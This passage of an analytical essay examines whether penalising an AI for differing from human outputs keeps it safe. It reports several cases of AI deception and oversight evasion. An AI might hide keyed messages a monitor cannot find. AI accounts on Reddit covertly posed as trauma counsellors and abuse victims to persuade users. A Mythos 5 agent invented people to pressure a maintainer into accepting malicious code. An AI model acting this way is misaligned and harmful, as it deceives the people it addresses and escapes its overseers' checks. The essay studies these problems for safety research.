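This differs from memorising the training data, which developers already knew to look for. The 100 million outputs might not overlap with the human answers used in training, so a search for copied answers would find none.

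Training can also have an equilibrium in which the discriminator fails to detect imperfect imitation. Arora and colleagues proved that, if generators can produce any single output, a mixture of roughly p/ε² of them can limit every discriminator of size p to nearly random guessing, and that one larger network can replace the mixture. The discriminator's best response is then to give every output a probability of one half of being human. In Goodfellow and colleagues' analysis, which assumed unlimited capacity, that response indicated perfect imitation. Arora and colleagues' proof shows that the equilibrium exists, but not that ordinary training will find it.

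More training examples do not solve the problem, because they help the discriminator find the best test in T, which here has an advantage of at most ε. Even someone who knew both distributions completely could not set the million parameters to do better. To catch the AI one output at a time, the discriminator would need to identify which outputs are on the list, but it has too few parameters to store the list or anything equivalent.

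Letting the discriminator judge several outputs together changes what it can test. *PacGAN* (2017) describes a discriminator that receives a group of outputs, all human or all generated, and gives one verdict on the group. A lack of variety is easier to see in a group than in a single item. If the AI has 100 million equally likely outputs, a batch of about 12,000 has an even chance of containing an exact repeat. Long human answers almost never repeat word for word, so a search for duplicates would tell the two apart, although it would need very large batches.

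### From missing variety to harm

This result does not prove that a limited discriminator permits dangerous behaviour. The AI in the proof chooses at random from a list of outputs that people produced. If 1% of human outputs are harmful, about 1% of the list will be too, and with 100 million items the two rates will typically differ by about 0.001 percentage points. The same reasoning applies to any harm specified before the list is drawn, even one that no test in T can detect, because the list is drawn at random, without regard to content.

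Occasionally the lack of variety is itself harmful. If people ask the AI for passwords, each one may look good, but an attacker who obtained the list would need at most 100 million guesses to break any of them. For most harms, the argument also requires that something push the AI towards harmful outputs in particular, and that the tests in T be poor at detecting that selection.

The task reward can supply the push, as it did in the earlier example of confident bluffing. The second premise has a simple formula. Suppose the AI gives harmful answers at rate h′ instead of the human rate h, but its harmful answers are otherwise typical of harmful human ones, and its harmless answers typical of harmless human ones. Then:

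class distance = (h′ − h) · a

Here a is the largest advantage any test in T has at telling harmful human outputs from harmless ones. If T contains the harm test itself, a is 1 and the formula agrees with the transfer argument. If a is 0.1, a class distance of 0.04 allows the harm rate to rise by 0.4, for example from 1% to 41%. If a is zero, as with the two sentences about drinking bleach, the harm rate can rise to 100% while the class distance stays at zero.

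Under this formula, a weak discriminator can be more effective than the position might suggest. Suppose a harmful answer earns 0.4 more reward than a harmless one, and λ is 10. Each additional unit of harm rate adds 0.4 in reward and 10a in penalty, so the penalty outweighs the gain whenever a exceeds 0.04. A discriminator only slightly better than chance at recognising the harm could be enough, although no choice of λ helps when a is zero.

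The calculation assumes that the harm is the only difference between the AI and people. Class distance is the largest advantage of any test in T, so the penalty depends only on the most revealing test. If a punctuation test already distinguishes the AI from people with an advantage of 0.04, a harm whose best test has a smaller advantage adds nothing to the penalty, unless T also contains a test that combines the two clues. A persistent but harmless quirk can therefore let an AI do some harm that would be penalized in an otherwise perfect imitator.

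Trainers could estimate a directly by collecting human outputs, labelling the harmful ones and checking how well the discriminator separates them. This would be a useful check on harms they can recognise, but it would not cover harms they had not thought of, and covering those was the main attraction of imitation. It would also miss harmful outputs of a kind that people never produce, which may be easier or harder to detect than the human kind.

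### The birthday-paradox experiments

The hundred-million-output AI is a construction in a proof, so it doesn't show that trained networks behave this way. Arora and Zhang (2017) tested whether they do in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* by estimating how many different images GANs could produce. Their method relies on the birthday paradox, the fact that in a group of 23 people there is an even chance that two share a birthday. Similarly, if a generator has N equally likely outputs, a repeat becomes likely in a batch of about √N.

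They generated a batch of images, had a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and checked those pairs by eye for near-duplicates. If batches of s images contained a near-duplicate pair at least half the time, they estimated that the generator could produce at most about s² distinct images.

Two of the methods tested on faces, DCGAN and a variant that combined three networks, produced duplicates at least half the time in batches of about 400. That implies each could generate fewer than about 160,000 distinct faces. The training set had over 200,000 photographs. A third method, ALI, needed batches of 1,000, which implies about a million distinct faces. Both figures are small next to the variety of human faces. The closest training photographs were not copies of the duplicated faces, so the networks had not just memorised their data.

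Stacked GAN, a network that generated small pictures of animals and vehicles, produced duplicates in batches of 50 for cars and frogs, which suggests about 2,500 distinct images of each. For aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships, duplicates appeared only in batches of 500, which suggests about 250,000 of each.

Arora and Zhang also trained a series of DCGANs on faces, varying only the size of the discriminator, with the largest about 64 times the size of the smallest. The variety of generated faces grew almost in proportion to discriminator size and then levelled off. This experiment bears most closely on the theory, since the number of outputs needed to fool a discriminator also grows almost in proportion to p. They described it as a crude first test that needed more extensive checking.

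The birthday test can greatly underestimate how many different images a generator produces. If one image appears 10% of the time and the rest of the output is enormously varied, a batch of 20 will probably contain a duplicate. Arora and Zhang answered that such unevenness is itself a failure to learn the distribution. The test also depends on a sensible measure of similarity. With pictures of bedrooms, the closest matches were mostly corrupted images with the same noise pattern, and the experiment was inconclusive.

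These were small image generators, so the 2017 figures do not indicate how varied the outputs of present-day language models are. They are evidence that ordinary training could produce the predicted lack of variety, but that lack has another possible explanation. Bai, Ma and Risteski (2019), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, noted that a well-trained discriminator can often tell a GAN's outputs from real data. If so, the class distance was never small, and the generators lacked variety because training had not reached its goal. Variety grew with discriminator size, which favours Arora and Zhang's explanation, but a larger discriminator might also have trained the generator better.

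### Larger classes need more human data

If small classes miss too much and unlimited ones are impossible to estimate, the trainers have to choose a class in between. A larger class can detect more harms, but it also contains more tests that separate the two samples by chance. This is the trade-off in the title of Zhang and colleagues' paper.

Rademacher complexity measures this second effect. It is roughly how well the functions in a class can match labels assigned by coin flips. A class that can match random labels on the available sample can also find a spurious difference between two samples from the same source. Zhang and colleagues proved that the generator's true class distance exceeds the best achievable by at most twice this complexity, plus an allowance for chance and another for incomplete training. The bound does not depend on the generator's size, so a very capable imitator does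 not by itself require more human data.

With a fixed neural discriminator, the sampling error falls in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of human outputs, so halving it takes four times as many outputs. If the trainers instead use a single-neuron class to bound every gradually changing test, the guaranteed error falls only as m^(−1/(d + 3)), where d is the number of dimensions. With 100 dimensions, halving that error takes 2^103, or about 10^31, times as many outputs.

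An overly large discriminator class would make measurements inaccurate and could also encourage copying. A discriminator with enough capacity to memorise the human sample could label everything outside it "machine", including new answers from the same people. The imitator's best response would then be to recite the answers in that sample. Zhang and colleagues saw this as why techniques that restrict the discriminator often improve GAN training.

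All these sample sizes come from worst-case bounds, and neural networks often learn from far fewer examples than such bounds require, so the direction of the trade-off is more reliable than the numbers.

### Fitting the discriminator to a known generator

Bai and colleagues argued that the dilemma arises partly from asking too much of the discriminator. It only has to separate people from the imitators that the trainers' network could become, not from every conceivable imitator. They therefore looked for classes of discriminators that are small enough to estimate but nearly as effective as a far larger class against one particular family of generators. They call this property restricted approximability.

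The design starts from the ideal discriminator D*, which depends only on the ratio of an output's human and AI probabilities. If both distributions belong to a known family, the logarithm of that ratio has a known form, and a discriminator can be built to represent any function of that form. For bell-curve distributions, single neurons are enough. Bai and colleagues also treated invertible neural networks, in which each output comes from exactly one setting of the random inputs. Running such a network backwards recovers the inputs, and their probability gives the probability of the output. A discriminator only slightly deeper than the generator can do this calculation for both distributions and subtract one log probability from the other.

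This avoids the hundred-million-output problem because an invertible network spreads its outputs over the whole space and cannot confine them to a list. The data required grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of dimensions, which is large but no longer exponential.

The guarantee also covers harms that nobody has specified. For invertible generators, Bai and colleagues' distance is at least the sum of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, one in each direction between the distributions. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation distance to half the square root of their distance. If their distance is 0.04, the total variation distance is at most 0.1, so no harm rate can exceed the human rate by more than ten percentage points. Their distance uses logarithms of probability ratios as scores, so a value of 0.04 is not directly comparable with a class distance of 0.04.

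The method also extends to generators whose outputs occupy only a thin slice of the space, as realistic images probably do. For these generators, the guarantee is in Wasserstein distance, which is less useful for safety because two outputs can be close together and have very different consequences, such as instructions to take 10 or 100 milligrams of a drug.

Three conditions limit how far trainers can rely on this result. The main theorems assume that the real distribution belongs to the generator's family, so some setting of the imitator's weights must reproduce human behaviour exactly. The family also has to be restricted, because arbitrary networks can probably produce pseudorandom outputs that no efficient test can identify. Finally, training has to reach a small distance, and Bai and colleagues had no efficient method guaranteed to do so. In their experiments, generators learned a circle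 and a spiral in two dimensions, and the distance found by ordinary neural discriminators closely followed the Wasserstein distance. Those results are encouraging about statistics in two dimensions, but a language model that answers open-ended questions belongs to a much larger family than any they analysed.

Trainers could instead choose the class of tests, T, to match the harms. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026) does something similar for decisions that must hold up when data differ from expectations. It compares distributions only through the losses that the available decisions could incur, which makes the necessary margin of safety easier to set. In an imitation penalty, T might consist of 1,000 harm tests. About 53,000 outputs from each source would be enough to estimate all their averages to within a percentage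 point, with 95% confidence for each source. But somebody would have to write the tests, and a trainer who had them could penalise the harms directly.

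## The case that human likeness is the wrong target

Suppose the discriminator is perfect, so that T contains every possible test and training always finds the best one. With a large enough λ, the AI must then reproduce the human reference distribution exactly, including its mistakes. In the first section's table of answers, people are confident and wrong 10% of the time. An AI that said "I don't know" in all those cases would be a better adviser, but its total variation distance from people would be 0.1, and at λ = 10 it would lose one point of reward. An AI that was confident and wrong 20% of the time, with correspondingly fewer correct answers, would receive the same penalty. Turing expected a machine playing his imitation game to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes, because accurate answers would reveal that it was a machine.

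Critics object to human likeness as a target because people do harm, people are limited, and passing for a person can itself be harmful. Improving the discriminator would not resolve any of these objections.

### Human conduct as a safety standard

If the distance between an AI's outputs and people's is zero, the AI does every kind of harm that shows in its outputs exactly as often as people do. A doctor with a one-in-a-million chance of giving dangerous advice in each answer may never give any in a career, but an AI with the same error rate that answers a billion questions a day gives dangerous advice about a thousand times a day. If the AI imitates one person, every copy also shares that person's blind spots, and a trick that fools one copy will probably fool the rest.

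People lie, flatter and bluff, and a faithful imitator will do so in the same situations. Many people behave well partly because others can catch and punish them. An AI that can read a whole company's email, or that works faster than anyone can check, is like a person nobody supervises. Cohen and Hutter's argument that hardly anyone would choose human extinction addresses the worst outcome, but not theft, favouritism or petty tyranny. Even a perfect imitation of someone with unprecedented power might be a bad thing to build.

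### Christiano's copycat

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano considers a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do and does it. He thinks the idea is more sensible than it first appears, mainly because such an agent would never do anything its user wouldn't do. But he objects that people and machines have different abilities. Even a machine that is superhuman in many ways may be unable to match people in others, so most realistic systems cannot mimic a person exactly in any rich domain. Their behavior therefore depends on how they approximate the person.

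His example is a robot learning to stack blocks. The human demonstrator succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses. The robot can stack the blocks only slowly, in ten seconds, but it can fail just as a person does. The natural logarithm gives these distances from the human:

| Robot's policy | Total variation distance | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
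| Always stacks slowly | 1 | 0.693 |
| Stacks slowly 95% of the time, fails 5% | 0.95 | 0.658 |
| Always fails | 0.95 | 0.593 |

The best imitation under the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the original GAN minimises, is to fail every time. Christiano points out that the same is true under several other natural definitions of "best". Total variation distance, however, ranks the last two policies equally.

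Adding a task reward helps, but how much depends on which distance the penalty uses. Suppose each completed stack earns 1 point. With total variation distance, the robot's best policy at any λ above 1 is to stack slowly 95% of the time. With the GAN loss and λ = 10, its best policy is to fail about 48% of the time, and once λ exceeds about 20, its best policy is to always fail. Both penalties have the same optimum when exact imitation is possible, so the trainers could not have predicted this difference from the earlier theory.

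The robot would do better here with a weaker discriminator. If the discriminator received only the finished pile and not the time taken, it could not detect slow stacking, and the robot could reach a class distance of zero with a 95% success rate.

The example also weakens the safety case. A perfect discriminator treats anything a person never does as equally conclusive evidence of a machine. Stacking blocks more slowly than any person would therefore gets the same penalty as throwing them at a bystander, and only the task reward favours one over the other. An AI that cannot match people loses the assurance of safety that made the copycat attractive.

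In the comments on *The AI That Pretends To Be Human*, Christiano wrote that training an AI to imitate a human may be harder than training it to do the task. A pocket calculator can multiply without a model of human error, but to pass for a person doing long multiplication, it would need to model forgotten carries, hesitations and misread digits. Because of this extra work, a developer who doesn't insist on human likeness may have a capable system sooner. Christiano called this disadvantage probably the most important problem with the scheme, which he saw as a baseline that would probably not work in general.

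Even a successful imitator is limited by the abilities of the humans it imitates. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the LessWrong forum, describes imitation as a way to get superhuman speed but not superhuman quality. That speed is still very useful. If a person would solve some problem once in a thousand attempts, 5,000 independent runs of an exact imitator have a better than 99% chance of producing at least one solution. But someone has to recognise the solution, and no number of runs will produce an idea that the reference humans could never have had.

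### When passing as human is the harm

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView without telling its users. On this Reddit forum of almost four million people, users post an opinion and award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own summary, describes three kinds of reply. Some came from language models that saw only the post. Others came from models that also received the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from their posting history. The rest came from a model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas. In every case a judge model picked the best of 16 drafts, and an account posted it after a random delay, usually about 15 minutes.

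The replies earned deltas 17%, 18% and 9% of the time respectively, compared with 3% for human replies. These figures come from 478 posts, excluding those that users later deleted. According to the team, no user suggested that an AI might have written the comments.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the forum's moderators had released, and found that the AI claimed an identity or experience of its own in 42.9% of them. Its personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). The researchers who ran the experiment argued that the importance of the topic justified breaking the forum's rules. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" (404 Media, *Reddit issuing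 formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*). The university said it would not publish the results.

Jaidka and Ahmed found that, compared with human replies, the AI comments were more adversarial and relied more on outside sources than on experience. A statistical discriminator might well have detected these accounts, even though the readers didn't.

However, even a perfect discriminator would not have prevented the lies. The transfer argument assumes that a harm test can classify an output from its text alone. But "I worked with abuse survivors for ten years" is usually true when a person writes it and always false when an AI does. If 5% of human comments contain such a claim and nearly all the claims are true, an exact imitator will also make them in 5% of its comments, and every one will be a lie. The two sets of text are identical, so the distance between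 them is zero. An AI that honestly says what it is would be immediately distinguishable from a human and receive the largest possible penalty.

The effect of covert persuasion is less clear. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment with participants who had consented and knew they might see persuasive material. Its result is a reason to be cautious about generalising from a forum where people come to have their views challenged. But the complaint about deception applies whether or not anyone changes their mind.

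An AI agent can also use false identities in an attack. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes one run in which an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used their accounts to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters, and had not told the agent to avoid social engineering. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) nevertheless treated the episode as a failure of alignment as well as security. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when the exercise was replayed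 in simulation, the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

The agent invented those people because they were useful for its task. An imitation penalty would discourage the attack if the reference humans would never attempt one, but it would also train the agent in the skill that makes an invented person convincing.

European Union law now requires much of the openness that the penalty discourages. Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system and to add machine-readable marks to generated content (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*). Systems already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. Organisations that use the systems must disclose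 deep fakes and AI-generated publications on matters of public interest. A company based outside the EU counts as a provider if it places a system on the EU market (European Commission, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*). Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Trainers could comply with the law and keep the penalty by adding the label after the discriminator has judged the text, or by attaching the same label to the human answers. To stop the imitator from claiming a career or a childhood, they could also ask the reference humans to write as an AI assistant would, without mentioning their own. These measures protect users when the developer wants to be honest, but they don't stop an operator from removing the label. Jaidka and Ahmed also argue that disclosure rules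 alone cannot deal with the way such systems manufacture credibility.

### Choosing better humans

The obvious reply to the objection that people do harm is to imitate careful people. This helps, but it doesn't reduce the imitation error. With ε = 0.04, replacing people who do harm in 1% of their answers with people who do harm in 0.01% lowers the transfer argument's limit only from 5% to 4.01%, because 4 percentage points of the limit come from the imitation error.

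Very careful people are also hard to identify. If a group produces three million outputs and none are harmful, the trainers can be about 95% confident that its harm rate is below one in a million. Few groups will produce that much material for inspection, and a spotless record in ordinary work is weak evidence of how people would act with extraordinary powers. Imitating only careful people also doesn't answer the objection about human limits, and may strengthen it if they decline to answer more often.

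Giving the reference humans longer to think would partly fix both problems, because they would make fewer hasty mistakes and could solve harder tasks. But *The AI That Pretends To Be Human* suggests a year per answer, and at that rate 10,000 answers would take 10,000 person-years. The discriminator would therefore have to judge what people could do in a year from examples of what they did in much less time.

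In the comments on that post, its author argued that a superior intelligence could judge human ability from general knowledge, much as we could tell that no chimpanzee had tied the cord on a spear. Another commenter offered a harder case, in which an AI submits AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional Go player, as its own solution to computer Go. A second AI would then have to judge whether humans could have built the program. People did build AlphaGo, but a discriminator familiar only with earlier Go programs might have rejected it as beyond human ability. The author may be right about crude cases like the spear, but AlphaGo is closer to the cases that matter.

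### Conditioning on success and bootstrapping

If the trainers keep only the successful human attempts, as Christiano preferred, the imitator no longer has to copy failures. The third set of replies in the Zurich experiment is a rough test of this, because the model that wrote them had learned from comments that earned deltas. That model earned deltas about three times as often as people did, but only half as often as the models that had no such examples. An unknown part of its lead over people came from the judge model's choice among 16 drafts.

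Conditioning helps the block-stacking robot less. Every human example now shows the blocks stacked in three seconds, which the robot cannot do, so all its policies are at the maximum distance from the examples. A task reward would lead it to stack the blocks slowly, but the penalty would no longer restrain it at all.

Selecting for success can also select for harm. If people succeed in a tenth of their attempts, and every harmful attempt succeeds, harm is ten times as common among the successes as among all attempts. This could easily happen where cheating works. Conditioning on success therefore weakens the objection about human limits but somewhat strengthens the one about human harm.

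To get past the human ceiling, Christiano preferred bootstrapping, in which the AI imitates a person working with AI assistants. For example, one AI might learn basic motions, and a person could then use it to demonstrate a complex task for a second AI to imitate. The second AI could in turn assist the next demonstrator. He expected this to work well if the basic scheme could get started. Demonstrating through the machine's own controls also removes some mismatches, since a person operating the slow robot would take ten seconds too.

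Bootstrapping lets imitation errors build up over generations. Suppose each imitator differs from its reference by at most 0.001 on any question, and each demonstrator consults ten copies of the previous imitator. By the same one-at-a-time replacement as in the nε bound, the second-generation imitator can differ by 0.001 + 10 × 0.001 = 0.011 from what perfect imitation would have given, and the third by 0.111. These are worst cases, and a demonstrator who checks the assistants' work could do much better. Each generation also puts the human in a more powerful and less familiar position, so bootstrapping answers the objection about human limits but weakens the evidence that the reference is safe.

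### Quantilizers

In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a compromise between imitation and optimisation. It ranks the actions a person might take by expected reward, keeps the best fraction q, weighted by how likely the person is to take each, and picks at random from those. When q = 1, this is pure imitation, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a search for the best action a person might conceivably take.

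The safety guarantee follows from a short calculation. Let D(a) be the probability that a person takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. Discarding all but a fraction q of the human distribution and rescaling the rest to add up to 1 can multiply a probability by at most 1/q, so

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Multiplying both sides by each action's harm and summing over all actions shows that expected harm also rises by a factor of at most 1/q.

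With q = 0.01 and a human harm rate of one in a million, the quantilizer picks at random from the 10,000 actions with the highest expected reward out of every million typical human actions. In the worst case, the one harmful action is among those 10,000, so the quantilizer's harm rate is 1 in 10,000, or 100 times the human rate. If harm is unrelated to reward, the rate stays at one in a million. In return for this possible increase in harm, the quantilizer's average choice is about 2.7 standard deviations better than the average human action, if the value of human actions follows a bell curve. Drawing 100 human actions and taking the best has the same limit on harm, because a harmful action can be chosen only if it is among the 100 drawn.

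A quantilizer's limit applies to each output separately, while the imitation penalty applies to an average. With the reward figures from the section on the transfer argument, the penalty would need a λ of about 4,000 to keep the harm rate below 1 in 10,000. A total variation distance of 0.04 also lets an AI spend 4% of its time on something no human would ever do, whereas a quantilizer never does this at any q. An ideal discriminator would give every output of a quantilizer with q = 0.01 at least about a 1% probability of being human.

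MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, adds that a quantilizer is unlikely to hand its task to an unrestrained optimiser if people would rarely do so. Taylor also proved that no other strategy gives a better reward for the same worst-case harm.

That result assumes that hidden effects are only ever harmful. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considered a case where they can also be good. Suppose half of human actions do 100 units of good that the reward function ignores, and half do 100 units of harm that it also ignores. The average hidden effect of human actions is zero, yet a quantilizer could select only the harmful half. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, pure imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

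Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, the designers wanted a hopping robot to travel forwards but rewarded it for leaning forwards. In all three tasks, quantilizers did better by the true measure than systems that maximised the flawed reward. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also substantially better than plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car out of a valley and at video pinball, the task where the theory offered a guarantee. A shortage of data may partly explain this, since the best 1% of 380 recorded games is about four games.

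A quantilizer that makes many decisions in a row can also make a harmful outcome much more than 1/q times as likely as it would be with a person deciding. Suppose a dangerous plan takes three steps, each of which a person would take 1% of the time, independently. A person would complete the plan once in a million attempts. If each step ranks in the top 1% of the options at that point, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will take all three every time. Applying the quantilizer once to whole plans restores the limit of 100 times, but it then has to commit to a fixed plan in advance or choose among plans that already specify how to respond to events.

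Quantilizers partly answer the objection about human limits, because they reliably do what people do only on their best days. In exchange, they do somewhat more of the harm that people do, and they still cannot go beyond what someone might have done. The deception problem also remains. If claiming to be a trauma counsellor wins arguments, and more than 1% of people in such arguments would make that claim, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may make it every time.

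## Whether a more powerful discriminator closes the gap

If a discriminator misses something, the natural remedy is to give it more computing power. Houshalter proposed this in *The AI That Pretends To Be Human*, with a discriminator smarter than the imitating AI so that it could see through any trick. Jessica Taylor replied that an AI could hide a message that only the holder of a key can read, and that writing such a message takes far less computation than finding it. The discriminator would then need exponentially more computing power. Houshalter thought the scenario very unlikely, since the AI would have to know that somebody meant to decode its output.

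Christiano argued more generally that an AI that wants to change a distribution in some important way has to choose only one change, whereas a discriminator has to consider all of them. He called this a huge asymmetry in the attacker's favour. The difficulty lies more in the computation needed to run every test than in the amount of data. About 1,600 outputs from each source are enough to estimate the averages of a trillion tests to within 0.1, with 95% confidence for each source, because the required sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests.

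Christiano doubted that the asymmetry mattered much for pure imitation, where nothing rewards the AI for exploiting it. It does matter for an imitation penalty, because the accompanying task reward can encourage the AI to exploit it.

### A small generator that large discriminators cannot catch

In *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (2022), Chen, Li and colleagues proved a version of the asymmetry under a cryptographic assumption. They used a pseudorandom generator, a short program that stretches a few truly random bits, called the seed, into many bits that look random. Under the standard definition (set out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, 2026), no polynomial-time algorithm can do more than negligibly better than guessing at telling the output from truly random bits. A polynomial-time algorithm's running time grows no faster than some fixed power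 of the input's length, such as the square or the cube, whereas an exponential running time might double with every added bit.

A generator with a 50-bit seed and a 200-bit output can produce at most 2^50 strings, about 10^15, out of roughly 10^60 possible ones. A discriminator could try every seed and label a string "machine" if any seed produces it. It would catch every generated string and mislabel fewer than one random string in 10^45, so the total variation distance is almost 1. A large computer could try all 2^50 seeds. But each extra seed bit doubles the search while barely slowing the generator, and at 300 bits there are more seeds than atoms in the observable universe.

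Chen and colleagues turn such a program into a neural network in four steps:

1. They start from a local pseudorandom generator, in which each output bit depends on a fixed number of seed bits, however long the output is. In the version they tested, that number is five. A rule for five bits has only 32 cases, so a tiny network can compute it, and the whole generator needs only a fixed number of layers.
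2. They read groups of output bits as binary fractions, which gives random-looking numbers between 0 and 1.
3. They feed these numbers into a second network, one that would produce the target distribution exactly if the numbers were truly random.
4. They replace the seed bits with the approximate signs of numbers drawn from a bell curve, the usual input to a GAN.

The proof that no polynomial-size discriminator can distinguish the final outputs from the target is by contradiction. Suppose one could. Combining it with the networks from steps 2 and 3 would give a test on the bits from step 1. A suitable cut-off would turn its score into a yes-or-no result that a polynomial-size circuit could compute. This circuit would distinguish pseudorandom bits from random ones, which the assumption rules out. The discriminator may be far larger and deeper than the generator, as long as small changes in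 its input don't change its score too sharply. Arora and colleagues' list of outputs had to grow with the discriminator, but here one small generator is enough.

The outputs nevertheless stay far from the target in Wasserstein distance, because they have too little variety. A generator with m seed bits can reach only about 2^m points, and the theorem covers targets so varied that no set of 2^m points comes close to most of their samples. In the 200-bit example, a counting argument shows that at least 97% of random strings differ from every generated string in more than 40 positions, so turning one distribution into the other means moving nearly all of the probability a long way. The second network would produce the target perfectly from truly random numbers, so the target is not too difficult for a network.

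An exponentially large discriminator would close the gap. A network of that size with a single hidden layer can approximate any test whose score changes gradually, and the largest difference in average score over all such tests is the Wasserstein distance. Taylor's estimate of exponential size is therefore correct in the worst case.

The assumption is that local pseudorandom generators exist whose output is longer than the seed by more than a constant factor (at least m^c bits from m, for some c above 1). Chen and colleagues describe this as widely believed, and cite several families of algorithms that provably cannot break the leading candidate, proposed by the cryptographer Oded Goldreich. They also trained four discriminators, with one to four hidden layers of 200 units, on Goldreich's generator with a 50-bit seed and a 200-bit output. On fresh data, all four did worse than a discriminator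 that always answers "one half". Training therefore failed to find a working test even though a large computer could have carried one out by searching through every seed.

### How much harm could such a generator do?

Chen and colleagues built their generator by hand and thought ordinary GAN training was quite unlikely ever to produce one like it. The way networks learn may bias them against such solutions, but nobody has shown this.

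The theorem also gives less reason to worry about harm than about distance. By the transfer argument, any harm test of polynomial size returns "yes" almost equally often for the generator and the target. Missing variety can be harmless. For example, programs that sample text from a language model usually take their random numbers from a pseudorandom generator. Suppose the model has exactly the human probabilities and the seed has 64 bits. If people might answer a question in 10^30 equally likely ways, the program can give at most about 2 × 10^19 answers. Its total variation distance from people is nearly 1, but no reader is worse off. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that outputs which pass every polynomial-time test should be good enough for people and for any later use.

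Taylor's hidden message poses a different problem, which enlarging T does not solve. The message's reader can test for it efficiently using a key. A discriminator of modest size could contain the same key, so T already includes this test, but training would have to guess the key to find the test.

A second theorem from Chen and colleagues implies that trainers would need a breakthrough in the theory of computation to prove that certain generators fool even small, shallow discriminators. Suppose a generator's output is longer than its random input by a logarithmic factor, and someone proved, without relying on unproven assumptions, that no discriminator with a fixed number of layers and slightly more than linear size can tell the output from uniform random numbers. A circuit that could decide whether the generator might have produced a given string could tell the two apart, so the proof would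 identify a specific problem that circuits of this size and depth cannot solve, even on average. It would show, for instance, that circuits with a fixed number of layers of threshold gates, which resemble simple neural networks, are weaker than circuits whose depth may grow slowly with the input (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹). When Chen and colleagues wrote, the best lower bounds for threshold circuits had not improved in more than two decades.

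Therefore, if a discriminator finds no difference between the imitator's outputs and those it imitates, the trainer should not expect a proof that every other discriminator of the same size would also fail to find one. This applies at least when the imitator generates more apparent randomness than it consumes.

### Do more capable models discriminate better?

In practice, the question is whether a more capable model makes a better discriminator. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play Turing's game with one another. The discriminator talks to either another copy of its own model or a different model instructed to imitate it, each half the time, and decides which one it is talking to. The main experiment had 2,160 games, with 25 or 40 for each pairing. The benchmark rank in the table comes from the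 Artificial Analysis index, which combines standard capability tests.

| Model | Correct as discriminator | Successful as imitator | Benchmark rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.0% | 72.7% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.2% | 72.1% | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.0% | 73.5% | 4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 57.8% | 56.5% | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 56.8% | 74.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 90.7% | 2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 51.3% | 39.5% | 8 |
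| Ministral 8B | 51.0% | 38.0% | 9 |
| Mistral Large | 44.8% | 49.5% | 7 |

Guessing would give 50% in the first column. More capable models generally did better, but GPT-5.4 was a large exception. It answered "different model" almost every time, so it was right in 36 of 38 games with Gemini and 39 of 40 with Opus, but in only 7 of 39 with its own copies. Its distinguishing advantage was therefore only about 0.13 against Gemini and 0.15 against Opus.

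Capability also helped the imitators. Opus was the second-best discriminator overall and wrongly rejected only one of 40 copies of itself. It caught Gemini in 22 of 40 games but GPT-5.4 in none of 40. A discriminator's average performance poorly predicts how it will do against a particular imitator, which is what matters in training.

More conversation helped only the strong discriminators. In a smaller experiment, Opus's success rate against Gemini rose from 40% with one turn to 90% with three or more. Gemini fooled Ministral 8B almost every time, regardless of the number of turns. Preparation could help the imitator just as much. After a single exchange with a genuine copy of Opus, Gemini fooled Opus every time.

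The most troubling result for an imitation penalty is that the discriminators seem to have relied largely on style and identity. Mitropolsky and colleagues repeated some pairings with instructions to ignore both and to ask at least one question of substance. Opus then caught Gemini in 1 of 25 games. Adding an instruction to ask hard questions raised this only to 5 of 25. Style is easy to change, so a penalty from such a discriminator might mostly train the imitator to write differently. However, these imitators were prompted rather than trained against the discriminator, and they were imitating other models rather than people. All nine models date from March 2026 or earlier.

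### Giving the discriminator access

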